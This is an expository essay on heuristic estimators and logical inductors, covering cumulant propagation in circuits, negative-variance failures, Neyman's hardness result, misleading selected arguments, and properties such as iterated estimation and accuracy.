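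- Sums of the form a⁴ + b⁴ and fourth powers are both more common near the bottom of the range, so they coincide more often than an even spread would suggest. This raises the estimate to 1.7%.
- Every fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5. Taking this into account makes a match about a third more likely and raises the estimate to 2.2%.

All four considerations are valid, but the last two moved the estimate away from the true answer, which is that no solution exists. Considering other divisors adjusts the estimate again, in no consistent direction. Checking more small cases is much more effective, because the chance of a solution falls quickly as a grows. After a modest number of checks, the estimated probability that no exponent above 3 has a solution reaches 99.99%.

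The estimate for n = 3 was more seriously wrong. Here the expected number of solutions grows slowly but without limit, from about one with a and b up to 100, to two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. The estimated probability of a solution is therefore 1. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen about 5% of the time if the estimate were right. The estimate treats each value of a as an independent chance of success, but an algebraic identity turns any solution for cubes into a larger one. More careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability falls from 1 to 0.

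Such a reversal seems unusual. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive integers, but the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988. The smallest solution has d = 422,481.

### From a proof checker to a heuristic estimator

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a purported proof. It reports that the statement is proved, that it is disproved, or that the proof doesn't work, which leaves open whether the statement is true. A heuristic estimator takes a quantity and a set of arguments and always returns a number. It needs a set because no single argument is final. If Alice has a reason to think a claim is true and Bob has a reason to think it is false, the estimator has to take both into account. Like a proof checker, it isn't expected to find the arguments itself.

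*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, in which the quantity to estimate is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, each of the twenty digits has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs the estimate is 78, which is exact. The estimator's task is to reflect the arguments it has received, even though a computer could find all the digits instantly. It also doesn't generalise from the digits already proved. A run of low digits would not lower its estimate for the next one, because that would be induction and the estimate is meant to be deductive.

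Christiano and colleagues describe a simple but bad estimator that accepts proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint. Suppose that A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The midpoint rule gives 1/2 for the product AB, where 1/4 would be sensible. It also gives 1/2 for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of the four products equals 1 and the rest equal 0, so they sum to 1, but their estimates sum to 2.

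To exclude such rules, the 2022 paper lists six desirable properties. Write G(X | Π) for the estimate of X given a set of arguments Π:

- The estimate of a constant is the constant: G(c | Π) = c.
- Estimates are linear: G(aX + bY | Π) = aG(X | Π) + bG(Y | Π).
- The estimator respects proofs. Anyone who can prove that X ≥ 0 can supply an argument that keeps the estimate of X from going below 0, whatever other arguments Π contains.
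- An irrelevant argument does not change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change it either.
- If nothing in Π gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY | Π) = G(X | Π)·G(Y | Π).

The fourth and sixth properties are informal because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six.

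Much of the difficulty is in combining arguments. One example is estimating the total weight of all round trips through a network that visit each point exactly once, where a trip's weight is the product of the weights of its links. A first estimate uses only the average link weight. It can be improved by looking at either the links leaving each point or the links arriving there, but the two results can differ widely. If all the weights are positive, the presumption of independence suggests applying both corrections, so if one multiplies the first estimate by 0.5 and the other by 0.8, the combined estimate is 40% of the first. This often works well, but when a few links are much heavier than the rest, the combined estimate can be worse than the first. The derivation involves picking links at random in proportion to their weights, so a very heavy link is likely to be picked twice. The corrections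 are then not independent, because a repeated link breaks two requirements at once, that a trip leaves each point only once and that it arrives at each point only once. Allowing for this fixes the estimate, but a person had to notice the problem first.

### Following averages through a circuit

Christiano and colleagues suggest circuits as a simpler setting in which to look for an estimator. A Boolean circuit combines input bits through gates such as AND, which outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and OR, which outputs 1 if at least one is. The task is to estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random.

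Consider z₁ AND (z₁ OR z₂), where each input is 1 half the time. The OR gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, so it outputs 1 with probability 3/4. If the two inputs of the AND gate were independent, its output would be 1 with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. But whenever z₁ is 1, the OR gate also outputs 1, so the circuit's output always equals z₁ and is 1 with probability 1/2.

The missing quantity is a covariance, defined as Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. It is zero for independent quantities and positive for quantities that tend to be high together. For bits, z₁ OR z₂ equals z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂, so its covariance with z₁ has three parts:

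- Cov(z₁, z₁) = 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.
- Cov(z₁, z₂) = 0, because the inputs are independent.
- Cov(z₁, z₁z₂) = 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

The covariance is therefore 1/4 + 0 − 1/8 = 1/8, and adding it to 3/8 gives 1/2.

The gates of an arithmetic circuit add or multiply real numbers. Christiano and colleagues draw the inputs from independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The simplest algorithm for estimating the average output, mean propagation, goes through the circuit gate by gate, adding the estimated means at each addition and multiplying them at each multiplication. Addition introduces no error, but multiplication can. For example, if z is an input, mean propagation estimates the average of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1.

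Covariance propagation also estimates the covariance of every pair of quantities. It then estimates the mean of a product XY as E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y), which is exact if the two means and the covariance are exact. For example, the factors of (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) have means 0 and 1, and their covariance is 1 because both contain z₂. Mean propagation estimates the mean of the product as 0, while covariance propagation gives the correct value, 1.

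The covariance of a product XY with a third quantity W is harder, because it depends on how all three vary together, and the algorithm has only information about pairs. It therefore uses a default:

Cov(XY, W) = Cov(X, W)·E[Y] + Cov(Y, W)·E[X]

This is what the covariance would be if X, Y and W were jointly Gaussian. Christiano and colleagues justify the choice by maximum entropy, which means using the most spread-out distribution compatible with what is known. For given means and covariances, that distribution is Gaussian.

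The default is sometimes wrong. Suppose a circuit takes a single input z and computes z², then z⁴ as z² × z², then z⁶ as z² × z⁴. Covariance propagation gives the correct averages for the first two, 1 and 3. For the third, it needs the covariance of z² and z⁴. The Gaussian default gives 4 for this covariance, but the true value is 12, so the estimated average of z⁶ is 1 × 3 + 4 = 7 instead of 15.

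The missing 8 is a third-order cumulant. A joint cumulant is the part of a relationship among several quantities that remains after accounting for all the smaller groups among them. The first-order cumulant of X is its mean, and the second-order cumulant of X and Y is their covariance. For three quantities the definition is

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

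When all three variables are z², their joint cumulant is 15 − 1 − 2 − 2 − 2 = 8. A joint cumulant is zero if some of its variables are independent of all the others. Christiano and colleagues therefore generalise the presumption of independence by setting every unknown cumulant to zero. Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to a chosen order and sets the rest to zero. Covariance propagation is the special case that stops at order two. This amounts to treating the variables as jointly Gaussian, since a Gaussian's cumulants above order two are all zero.

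A circuit with a thousand gates has about half a million pairs of quantities, and far more groups of three or four, so tracking every cumulant soon takes too much computation. An argument is a list of the cumulants worth tracking, and the algorithm combines two arguments by merging their lists. In the circuit z₁ AND (z₁ OR z₂), the whole argument would be "track the covariance between the two inputs of the last gate".

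The version that Wu and colleagues use for random networks replaces the list with a fixed rule that depends on a setting K. The algorithm estimates all cumulants up to order K in every layer. If K is odd, it also estimates the cumulants of order K + 1 whose entries come in matching pairs. With K = 1, for example, it estimates every mean and variance but no covariance between different entries.

In 2022 there was little evidence that this works. Christiano and colleagues wrote that covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and that higher cumulants helped further, but they published no experiments. They also noted that it is easy to build circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than making no estimate at all.

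### Negative variances

Cumulant propagation has all the properties on the list except respect for proofs. It can estimate a negative variance, which is impossible because a variance is the average of a squared number. For example, suppose five quantities y₁ to y₅ each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with each neighbour. Nobody has calculated the other covariances, so the algorithm sets them to zero. In the alternating sum y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅, the five variances contribute 5 to the estimated variance. Each of the four neighbouring pairs has opposite signs and contributes −2 × 0.9, for a total of −7.2, so the estimate is −2.2.

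The zeros caused the error. If y₁ and y₃ each have a covariance of 0.9 with y₂, they must also resemble each other, with a covariance of at least 0.62. Zero was a reasonable guess for two quantities with no known connection, but y₁ and y₃ are connected through y₂.

Christiano and colleagues reject the obvious patch of replacing any negative estimate with zero once someone has proved that the quantity is a square. The patch discards the information behind the estimate and substitutes the smallest possible value. In its simple form, it also breaks linearity. Ignoring the known covariances would avoid negative estimates too, but those covariances are strong evidence, and a rule that discarded them would probably have to discard almost all other evidence as well.

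Maximum entropy does better. Under the most spread-out distribution with the known variances and covariances, y₁ and y₃ are independent once y₂ is fixed, which makes their covariance 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Quantities three places apart have a covariance of 0.9³, or 0.729, and those four places apart have 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The variance of the alternating sum is then

5 − 7.2 + 4.86 − 2.92 + 1.31 ≈ 1.06

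We still presume independence here, but only after accounting for the known connection. When the known covariances form a chain like this one, or a branching tree, a computer can find the answer in time proportional to the number of quantities. A slower method, tracking every pair, works for covariances in general.

Such a repair isn't available for higher-order cumulants. Suppose that X has mean 0, variance 1, third and fifth cumulants of zero, and a fourth cumulant of 100, so it occasionally takes extreme values. If the sixth cumulant is unknown, cumulant propagation sets it to zero. The estimated average of (100X − X³)² is then below −8,000, although a square can't have a negative average. Maximum entropy can't supply a better value, because no distribution with these cumulants has the greatest entropy. Adding a tiny probability of a very large value to a Gaussian can produce the required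 fourth cumulant. As that value is made larger and rarer, the entropy approaches that of the pure Gaussian without reaching it, and the sixth cumulant grows towards infinity. In some other cases, which involve six variables, a distribution of greatest entropy does exist, but Christiano and colleagues know of no fast way to approximate the resulting estimate.

### Has anyone found an estimator since?

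*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024), a doctoral thesis with a chapter of joint work from ARC, describes an estimator for Boolean circuits that is linear, respects proofs and runs in polynomial time. The estimator collects every proved inequality relating the circuits' probabilities of outputting 1, such as "this circuit outputs 1 at least as often as that one". It adds equations that must hold between versions of the same circuit with different inputs fixed, then finds some set of numbers that satisfies all these constraints.

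But many sets of numbers would usually do, and Neyman concedes that the choice among them is "in some sense arbitrary". Choosing the centre of the permitted region violates another of the six properties, though it seems more natural. With three circuits about which nothing is known, the centre gives each a probability of 1/2. Suppose we add a fourth circuit that outputs 1 when the other three all do, and supply only the inequalities that would hold whatever the three circuits were. The estimate for the first circuit then moves from 1/2 to 14/25, even though we have learned nothing about it.

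Neyman also proved that some reasonable demands conflict. If a fast estimator is linear, respects proofs and never gives a probability below 0 or above 1, then P = PP. That would make it possible to count the solutions of any logical formula quickly, which few computer scientists believe can be done. The proof uses formulas made of k clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins three variables by "or" and any variable may carry a "not". The positions of the "nots" are treated as extra inputs. There is a short proof that the formula is true for a fraction (7/8)ᵏ of all inputs, and there are 8k short proofs that it is false whenever a particular clause fails in a particular way. Because the estimator respects proofs, its estimates average 0 over the inputs covered by each proof of falsity. None of them is negative, so every input that makes the formula false gets an estimate of 0. The other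 estimates are at most 1, so the overall average is (7/8)ᵏ only if they all equal 1. The estimator is therefore right about every input, and by linearity it counts the solutions of every such formula exactly.

This doesn't rule out an estimator with the original six properties, because they require an estimate to stay between 0 and 1 only when someone has supplied a proof for that particular circuit. But it does suggest that a fast estimator may sometimes have to give impossible estimates. Such an estimator can still be useful. Neyman tested a related method, which can also return values outside the range from 0 to 1, on ten thousand random formulas with ten variables and five clauses. The method is based on how each variable appears in a formula, and it accounted for 78% of the variation in the formulas' true probabilities.

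In October 2024, Christiano and colleagues still called the heuristic estimator hypothetical. They proposed a further requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In the square-root example, an estimator that has seen only the proof about √101 should expect its estimate to still be 90.5 after it sees the next proof. They noted that a program could pass this test by recognising questions about its own output and giving the required answer, which would defeat the purpose. They also tried requiring the errors to average out over a known collection of problems, but they concluded from two case studies that this was unlikely to succeed.

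No estimator with all six properties appears to have been published since. Wu and colleagues used a different standard in 2026. Their main theorem requires cumulant propagation to be accurate on average over random weights as the network's layers become very wide. An algorithm can meet that standard and still give an impossible answer for a particular network.

### Selected arguments

A valid proof could make even an ideal estimator's estimate less accurate, a weakness that proof checkers do not share. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 then raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

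Someone who chooses which proofs to present can distort the estimate much more. A sum of a million terms, each either 0.001 or −0.001 with no visible pattern, will probably be within two or three units of zero. But a person who submits calculations of only the positive terms, about half of the million, will push the estimate to about 500. Every result is correct, but the estimator has no information about how the person chose them, so it doesn't predict that the remaining terms are negative.

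With infinitely many terms the estimate may never settle. Christiano and colleagues consider sums such as

X = f(1)/1^(2/3) + f(2)/2^(2/3) + f(3)/3^(2/3) + …

where each f(x) is 1 or −1 without any pattern. The squares of the terms add up to about 3.6, so X is almost certainly finite and probably within a few units of zero. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and so do the negative terms in the other direction. However many terms the estimator has already seen, someone can still drive the estimate as high as they like with more positive ones, and someone else can then drive it as low as they like.

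Two natural remedies fail. One is to prove that the quantity lies within fixed limits. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity between −1 and 1 for which selected arguments can push the estimate back and forth between those limits forever. The other is to hold a debate, in which one side argues for a high value and the other for a low one. Suppose that f(x) is 2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise, so it still averages zero. Each term adds 2 units, before division, for the side arguing for a high value, but only 1 for its opponent. The opponent's terms are more common and so come slightly earlier in the sum, where they count for more, but not by enough to make up the difference. If the two sides take turns forever, the estimate goes to infinity although the true sum is finite.

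Christiano and colleagues reply that the estimate is still a reasonable belief if nobody selected the arguments to mislead. Otherwise, a reasoner should also consider where the arguments came from. If someone searched for the strongest case for a high value and found only a weak one, that is evidence for a lower value. A heuristic estimator can't make this inference because its input doesn't include how the arguments were chosen. The reply seems fair as far as it goes, since judging what an argument implies is a different task from judging why someone offered it.

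They also say that the problem seems to affect only "poorly behaved" quantities. This matters more, because they want an estimator that, once given the standard argument about the twin primes, would keep roughly the same answer whatever misleading arguments followed. But they have no definition of a well-behaved quantity, and the example between −1 and 1 shows that provable limits are not enough to make a quantity well behaved. They accept that the whole project would be in question if selected arguments could prevent estimates from settling for quantities in general.

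## Would a logical inductor accept a heuristic argument?

Christiano and colleagues argued in 2022 that a logical inductor would not change its probability for the twin prime conjecture just because someone noticed the heuristic argument for it. But it would eventually learn to trust such arguments after seeing that their predictions were good. They added that mathematicians are in much the same position, since they rely on reasoning that often works but that nobody has formalised. In a footnote, they said that a neural network trained to predict which mathematical statements are true might similarly become a good heuristic estimator. But they wanted to understand what such a network had learned, which a description of its training would not explain.

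A logical inductor would not accept a heuristic argument, because it takes only theorems as input. A deductive process could publish most of the twin prime argument, including the prime number theorem and the facts about divisibility, but not the presumption that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" have no further connection, because nobody has proved that. A logical inductor has no rule for setting a price based on the absence of a known connection.

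The qualification is harder to assess, because it depends on which predictions the inductor gets to see.

### A trader that follows heuristic arguments

Christiano and colleagues gave no worked example, but we can construct one. Let M be 10^(2ⁿ), which has 2ⁿ + 1 digits, and let φₙ be the sentence "at least one twin prime pair starts between M and M + (ln M)²". A finite check settles each φₙ. But the number of digits in M roughly doubles each day, reaching about a quadrillion on day 50, so a trader whose running time is polynomial in n eventually can't write them all out, let alone search for primes near M.

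The trader can still use the heuristic argument. The simplest version gives each number in the range a 1/(ln M)² chance of starting a pair, so the expected number of pairs is 1. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one pair is 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Correcting for small divisors raises the expected number to 1.32 and the probability to 73%.

Suppose the price of φₙ on day n stays near 50 cents. A trader that acts on the corrected argument buys one share, waits for the deductive process to settle the sentence, and then buys a share in a later one. If the argument is right, the trader gains 23 cents a share on average. Because it never has more than one bet open, its losses should stay limited while its gains grow forever. A logical inductor therefore can't keep the price near 50 cents, or even at 63 cents, where the trader would still gain about 10 cents a share.

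The uncorrected argument also gives 63% for pairs of the form x and x + 1. A trader that relies on this estimate to bet on these pairs loses every time, until its budget runs out and its orders stop affecting the price. The price could therefore fall to zero even if nobody had noticed that one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

So far, though, this result doesn't depend on the argument. A trader with 0.73 hard-coded would do just as well as one that derived it. The market also contains traders for 0.72 and 0.74, and it can find the best one from the results. So a price that approaches 73 cents doesn't show that the inductor has accepted an argument.

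Varying the distance between the primes gives a better test. For x and x + 6, neither number is a multiple of 3 two thirds of the time, compared with one third for x and x + 2. This doubles the expected number of pairs to 2.64 and raises the probability of at least one pair to 93%. For x and x + 30, the same calculation gives 3.52 pairs and 97%. A short program that does this calculation for any distance can make money on distances of 2, 4 and 6, then bet its profits on a distance of 30 before the deductive process has settled any sentence about that distance. The algorithm allows this because a budget limits only a trader's total losses, so a trader that is already ahead can place larger orders.

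This seems a fair reading of "learn to trust such arguments", but the trust still comes from the trader's record. Another program might use the same calculation for distances up to 6 and bet the opposite way at 30, and its record would be equally good until then. The second program would probably start with less weight, because longer programs tend to come later in the list of traders, but nothing else would favor the first program.

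The record also builds up slowly. If the shortest proof of φₙ has about 4ⁿ characters, and the deductive process publishes only proofs of up to n characters by day n, it has settled about ten of these sentences by day one million.

Learning from results has an advantage over a purely deductive method. Christiano and colleagues imagine that, after some point, p + 2 is composite every time anyone checks a prime p. They agree that nobody should keep betting at the heuristic odds, because the observations would eventually outweigh the argument. In a logical inductor, the heuristic trader would run out of money. A deductive estimator would keep its old estimate until somebody supplied an argument that explained the failure.

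### Betting on the conjecture itself

No finite check settles the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes. A trader that follows the heuristic argument, which gives the claim probability 1, should buy shares in it at any price below a dollar. If a proof appears, the shares pay out. Until then, the shares are worthless in some plausible worlds, so the trader can't buy more than its budget covers. It might resell some at a profit if the price rises, but it can't do this forever because the price converges.

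Its success with the sentences φₙ doesn't force the price up either. Whenever φₙ is true, the deductive process eventually proves that another twin prime pair exists, but no finite number of such proofs implies that there are infinitely many pairs. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, criticise logical induction on these grounds, saying that it gives no information about how a claim P(x) about particular numbers relates to the claim that some x satisfies P. This seems slightly too strong, since the deductive process can publish "if P(5), then some x satisfies P" as a theorem. But no theorem leads from finitely many cases to a general law. Gaifman's condition would connect the two, but logical inductors do not satisfy it.

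If the axioms prove or refute the twin prime conjecture, its price converges to 1 or 0 regardless of the heuristic argument. If they do neither, non-dogmatism requires only that the price converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

The argument might still affect the price indirectly. A trader could bet on many conjectures that have heuristic support, such as Fermat's last theorem for each separate exponent, and use the profits from those later proved to bet on the twin prime conjecture. But this record would cover only conjectures that get settled, and the logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about a single sentence on a particular day. "Eventually learn to trust" is therefore well supported for long sequences of sentences that get settled, but only a possibility for the twin prime conjecture, which Christiano and colleagues used as their example.

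Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a different kind of bet, based on a game devised by the logician Jaakko Hintikka. The owner of a share in "some x satisfies P" can exchange it for a share in "at least one of these numbers satisfies P", for any finite set the owner chooses. For a share in "every x satisfies P", the opponent chooses the finite set and the owner must accept the exchange.

We can write the twin prime conjecture as "for every N, there is a twin prime pair above N", so the opponent names some thresholds and the owner replies with a list of candidates. Only the largest threshold matters. Suppose it is 10¹⁰⁰. The heuristic argument predicts about one pair in every 40,000 numbers there. If the owner replies with the next million numbers, they can expect about 25 pairs, and the chance of finding none is less than one in ten billion. In this market, someone who trusts the heuristic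 argument can make money on the conjecture itself without waiting for a proof.

However, the price then measures how likely the owner is to win the game, which requires naming suitable numbers. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that traders no longer have the usual incentive to push the price up to their probability that the sentence is true. They connect this with constructivism, the view that a claim that something exists needs a way to produce it. They also prove that some such compromise is unavoidable, because for a class of sentences with enough alternations of "for every" and "there is", no computable rule for valuing shares converges to $1 for every true sentence and $0 for every false one.

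### Deductive and inductive estimates

A logical inductor responds to the heuristic trader's track record, whereas a heuristic estimator is supposed to respond to the argument's content. Christiano and colleagues call the first kind of reasoning inductive and the second deductive. Their definition of a heuristic estimator doesn't enforce the difference. A program that runs a circuit on random inputs and averages the results also returns a best guess about a quantity, so it qualifies. They wanted to exclude such programs but could not say formally how, and they explain what they mean by analogy with causal models.

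A causal model arranges variables in an order and states how each depends on the earlier ones. Forward reasoning works out probabilities for later variables from earlier ones, while backward reasoning infers what probably came earlier from something observed later. Neyman's thesis gives a medical example of backward reasoning. One person in a thousand has a disease, and a test is ten times as likely to be positive for people who have it as for people who don't, so a positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 1%. Working out how often the test will be positive in a given population is forward reasoning and requires no test results.

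Facts about a circuit have a logical order rather than a temporal one. Structural facts follow from the circuit's definition, and its outputs on particular inputs follow from those facts. Someone who samples the outputs infers that some structural fact makes them 1, without learning which fact. A deductive estimator starts from the definition and tries to derive the fact.

Christiano and colleagues admit that the analogy is loose, because a circuit's behaviour is fixed and there is no real probability distribution over what its structure might be. They also expect realistic reasoning to need both deduction and evidence from the circuit's outputs. After enough samples, that evidence can completely outweigh the deductive estimate.

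Sampling can be deterministic, so randomness is not what separates it from deduction. A program could choose its test inputs with a fixed, complicated function f and average the circuit's outputs on f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on. Computer scientists strongly believe that there are functions for which these averages approach the right value for every circuit. Such a program gives the same answer on every run, but it explains no more than ordinary sampling does. A logical inductor is also deterministic, and its only input is a list of theorems, yet it uses settled sentences as evidence about unsettled ones.

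The clearest example is a sum of many terms. Suppose a function f assigns a digit from 0 to 9 to each of 2²⁵⁶ inputs, and nobody knows anything else about it. The default estimate of the sum of its values is 4.5 × 2²⁵⁶, or about 5.2 × 10⁷⁷. Someone then evaluates f on 1,000 random inputs and gets 7 every time.

Each of these results is 2.5 higher than expected, so a deductive estimator raises its estimate by 2.5 for each one, or 2,500 in total, and leaves its estimate of every other term at 4.5. An inductive reasoner concludes that f probably returns 7 nearly everywhere and raises the estimate by about 2.9 × 10⁷⁷.

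Nobody betting on the sum would choose the deductive estimate. But the inductive update depends on how many values the reasoner has already seen, what it expected of f beforehand, and whether the 1,000 inputs are representative. The deductive update needs only the gap between each value and its previous estimate, so it would be the same even if someone had searched for inputs that give 7 and hidden the others.

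Christiano and colleagues had several reasons for studying the deductive part alone. Statisticians already have a large literature on learning from samples, while convincing heuristic arguments remain almost entirely informal, so easy progress might be possible. They doubted that a single simple theory could cover all reasoning about uncertain quantities, but thought the deductive part might have general rules, as logic does. They also hoped that studying it would help explain why machine learning systems behave as they do.

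A deductive argument isn't necessarily a good explanation. Running a circuit on every possible input proves that it always outputs 1. Christiano and colleagues count this as a valid deductive argument but a bad explanation, because it replaces one surprising fact with 2ⁿ separate facts, one for each input, that all happen to agree.

### The two formalisms compared

| | Logical inductor | Heuristic estimator |
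|---|---|---|
| Input | A growing list of theorems | A quantity and a set of arguments |
| Output | A price for every sentence, revised each day | One estimate of the quantity |
| Standard of success | No polynomial-time trader makes unlimited gains at limited risk | Six properties, two of them informal, and agreement with arguments that mathematicians find convincing |
| Role of arguments | None directly, though a trader may follow one | The only reason to revise an estimate |
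| Guarantee | Accurate prices in the long run, with no useful deadline | None for the full list of properties |
| Running time | Finite, but far too long for practical use | Meant to be short relative to the length of the arguments |
| Known instance | One for every deductive process | None with all six properties |

The difference in the last row probably results largely from the difference in the third. The logical induction criterion is a precise mathematical statement, so Garrabrant and colleagues could prove that an algorithm satisfies it. Christiano and colleagues had no complete statement to prove, so they proposed collecting examples, each consisting of a quantity, an informal argument about it, and the estimate that the argument supports. A good estimator should return roughly that estimate once someone has translated the argument into its formal language. Because a program could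 pass by storing the answers, they planned to keep a large set of examples private and test candidates on those. They would have judged a deductive method inductively, by its results on examples, which is reasonable while nobody can define the idea precisely.

A fast heuristic estimator and a program that supplies it with arguments could also serve together as a trader, and no such trader could exploit a logical inductor.

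### Predicting one's own errors

The closest formal parallel between the two theories concerns a reasoner's estimates of its own later estimates. If someone expects to raise their probability for rain after reading tomorrow's forecast, they should raise it now. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors have this property in the long run, in a self-trust theorem called "no expected net update".

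In Christiano and colleagues' 2024 paper on heuristic estimators, the corresponding property is iterated estimation. Let Π′ be a set of arguments and Π a larger set that contains it. Then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

When the estimator has been given only Π′, its prediction of what it would estimate for Y given all of Π should equal its current estimate of Y.

A second property, error orthogonality, says that no other estimate should help to predict the error:

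G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0, where Π contains both Π₁ and Π₂

An example shows why Π has to contain the other sets. Let Y be the sum of twenty digits, one from each of the square roots of 101 to 120, let X be the digit from √101, and suppose the outer estimator has seen no arguments. If the estimate of Y takes the proof about √101 into account, knowing X doesn't help predict the remaining error, and the expression is zero. But if the estimate of Y ignores that proof while the estimate of X uses it, the error in Y tends to be positive when X is high, so anyone who knew X could improve the estimate of Y. The outer estimate should then be 8.25, the variance of a random digit.

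Logical induction has a counterpart to this property as well. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "no expected net update under conditionals". Write Eₙ for the inductor's expectation on day n and m for a specified later day. The theorem implies that

Eₙ[(X − Eₘ[X]) · w] approaches 0

for any weight w between 0 and 1 that can be calculated suitably from prices up to day m. The weight has the same role as G(X | Π₁) in error orthogonality, since it stands for something the reasoner will know by the time it makes the later estimate.

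The two closely resemble each other, but they involve different comparisons. A logical inductor's estimates are compared with its estimates on a later day, when it will have received more theorems of every kind, whereas a heuristic estimator's are compared with those it would give after reading particular extra arguments. The inductor's equations hold only in the limit, while the estimator's should hold exactly. Garrabrant and colleagues derived their theorems from the requirement that traders cannot exploit the inductor's prices. If today's price reliably fell below the expected later price, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. Christiano and colleagues had no comparable derivation of iterated estimation from a more basic requirement.

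The parallel with logical induction is weak evidence that the 2024 paper took these properties from it. The paper draws iterated estimation from the law of iterated expectations in probability theory, and error orthogonality from a stronger law about conditional expectations. Both laws are standard, so two groups could easily have started from them separately. Garrabrant and colleagues had proved a theorem titled "Iterated Expectations" eight years earlier, but the 2024 paper discusses their work as an example of inductive reasoning that gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far.

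### Why accuracy was not a substitute

Iterated estimation and error orthogonality gave little help in designing an estimator. Even the simplest equation that follows from either contains the estimator's own program, so the equations don't say what to return for an ordinary sum or product. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that replaces the outer estimate with a real average over a known collection of problems. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if

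E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0

where the average is over problems Y drawn from the collection. With X = 1, this means that the errors average zero. With X = f(Y), a property called self-accuracy, it means that nobody could improve the estimates by multiplying them all by the same constant.

For example, suppose Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3b has an error of 2a, which averages zero and is independent of the estimate, so 3b is accurate with respect to 1 and to itself. But it is not accurate with respect to a, because the average of 2a × a is 2. Adding 2a to the estimate removes the error.

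An estimator is accurate with respect to X if adding a multiple of X can't reduce its average squared error. This suggests combining arguments by linear regression. If each argument yields an estimate, regression finds the linear combination with the smallest average squared error, and that combination is accurate with respect to each estimate. Christiano and colleagues tested this approach on two problems.

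The first was to estimate the average product of several normal variables with mean zero. For four variables the answer is

Cov(1, 2)·Cov(3, 4) + Cov(1, 3)·Cov(2, 4) + Cov(1, 4)·Cov(2, 3)

with one term for each way of dividing the variables into pairs. Twenty variables have about 655 million such pairings, and the number soon becomes unmanageable. Some groups of terms are easy to add together, though. If we split the twenty variables into five groups of four and pair them only within groups, we cover 243 pairings by multiplying five short sums.

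Each such partial sum is a reasonable estimate, so the question is how to combine two of them. When the covariances are independent random numbers with variance 1, combining the sums by regression requires counting the pairings they have in common. Christiano and colleagues proved that this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any logical formula. They conjecture that no other fast method of combining the sums would be accurate either. One can approximate the count by drawing random pairings from one sum and checking whether they occur in the other. But the resulting method can take exponential time if the sums are nearly identical, for instance if they contain huge numbers of pairings and differ in only one.

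The second problem was the permanent of a square matrix. You calculate it by choosing one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiplying them, and adding up the products for every possible choice. One rough estimate uses only the total of all the entries, another uses the total of each row, and a third uses the total of each column. Here regression can combine the three efficiently, but it can return a negative number for a matrix with no negative entries. This happens for a three-by-three matrix with a single 1 and eight zeros. Its permanent is 0, and so are the row and column estimates. The estimate from the overall total is slightly positive, and regression subtracts a multiple of it, so the result is negative.

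A more natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the overall one. This applies both corrections in turn, as in the earlier example of round trips through a network. It gives 0 for this matrix, and it never gives a negative estimate when no entry is negative. But its errors don't average zero over any natural collection of matrices that Christiano and colleagues know of. It therefore fails the standard of accuracy, which the other method meets even though it can return impossible answers.

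The 2024 paper describes the choice of collection as perhaps the greatest weakness of accuracy. An estimator is supposed to express what follows from a set of arguments, but the arguments don't determine which other problems to average over. The paper concludes that accuracy is not an adequate replacement, and it has no satisfactory formal property to suggest instead. In 2026, Wu and colleagues judged cumulant propagation by its average performance over random weights, and so accepted the kind of background distribution that the earlier researchers had hoped to avoid.

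### Arbitrage as a test

In 2022, Christiano and colleagues still left one role for logical induction. They suggested that theories of inductive reasoning might help clarify the standards for judging a heuristic estimator, even though those theories don't supply an estimator.

Arbitrage, making a certain profit from inconsistent prices, seems a good candidate for such a standard. For example, the midpoint rule's estimates for four products summed to 2, although exactly one of the products equals 1 and the rest equal 0. If these estimates were prices, someone could sell all four for $2 and later pay out $1. Cumulant propagation can be exploited in the same way when it estimates a variance of −2.2, because someone would be paid $2.20 to accept something that can't be worth less than zero.

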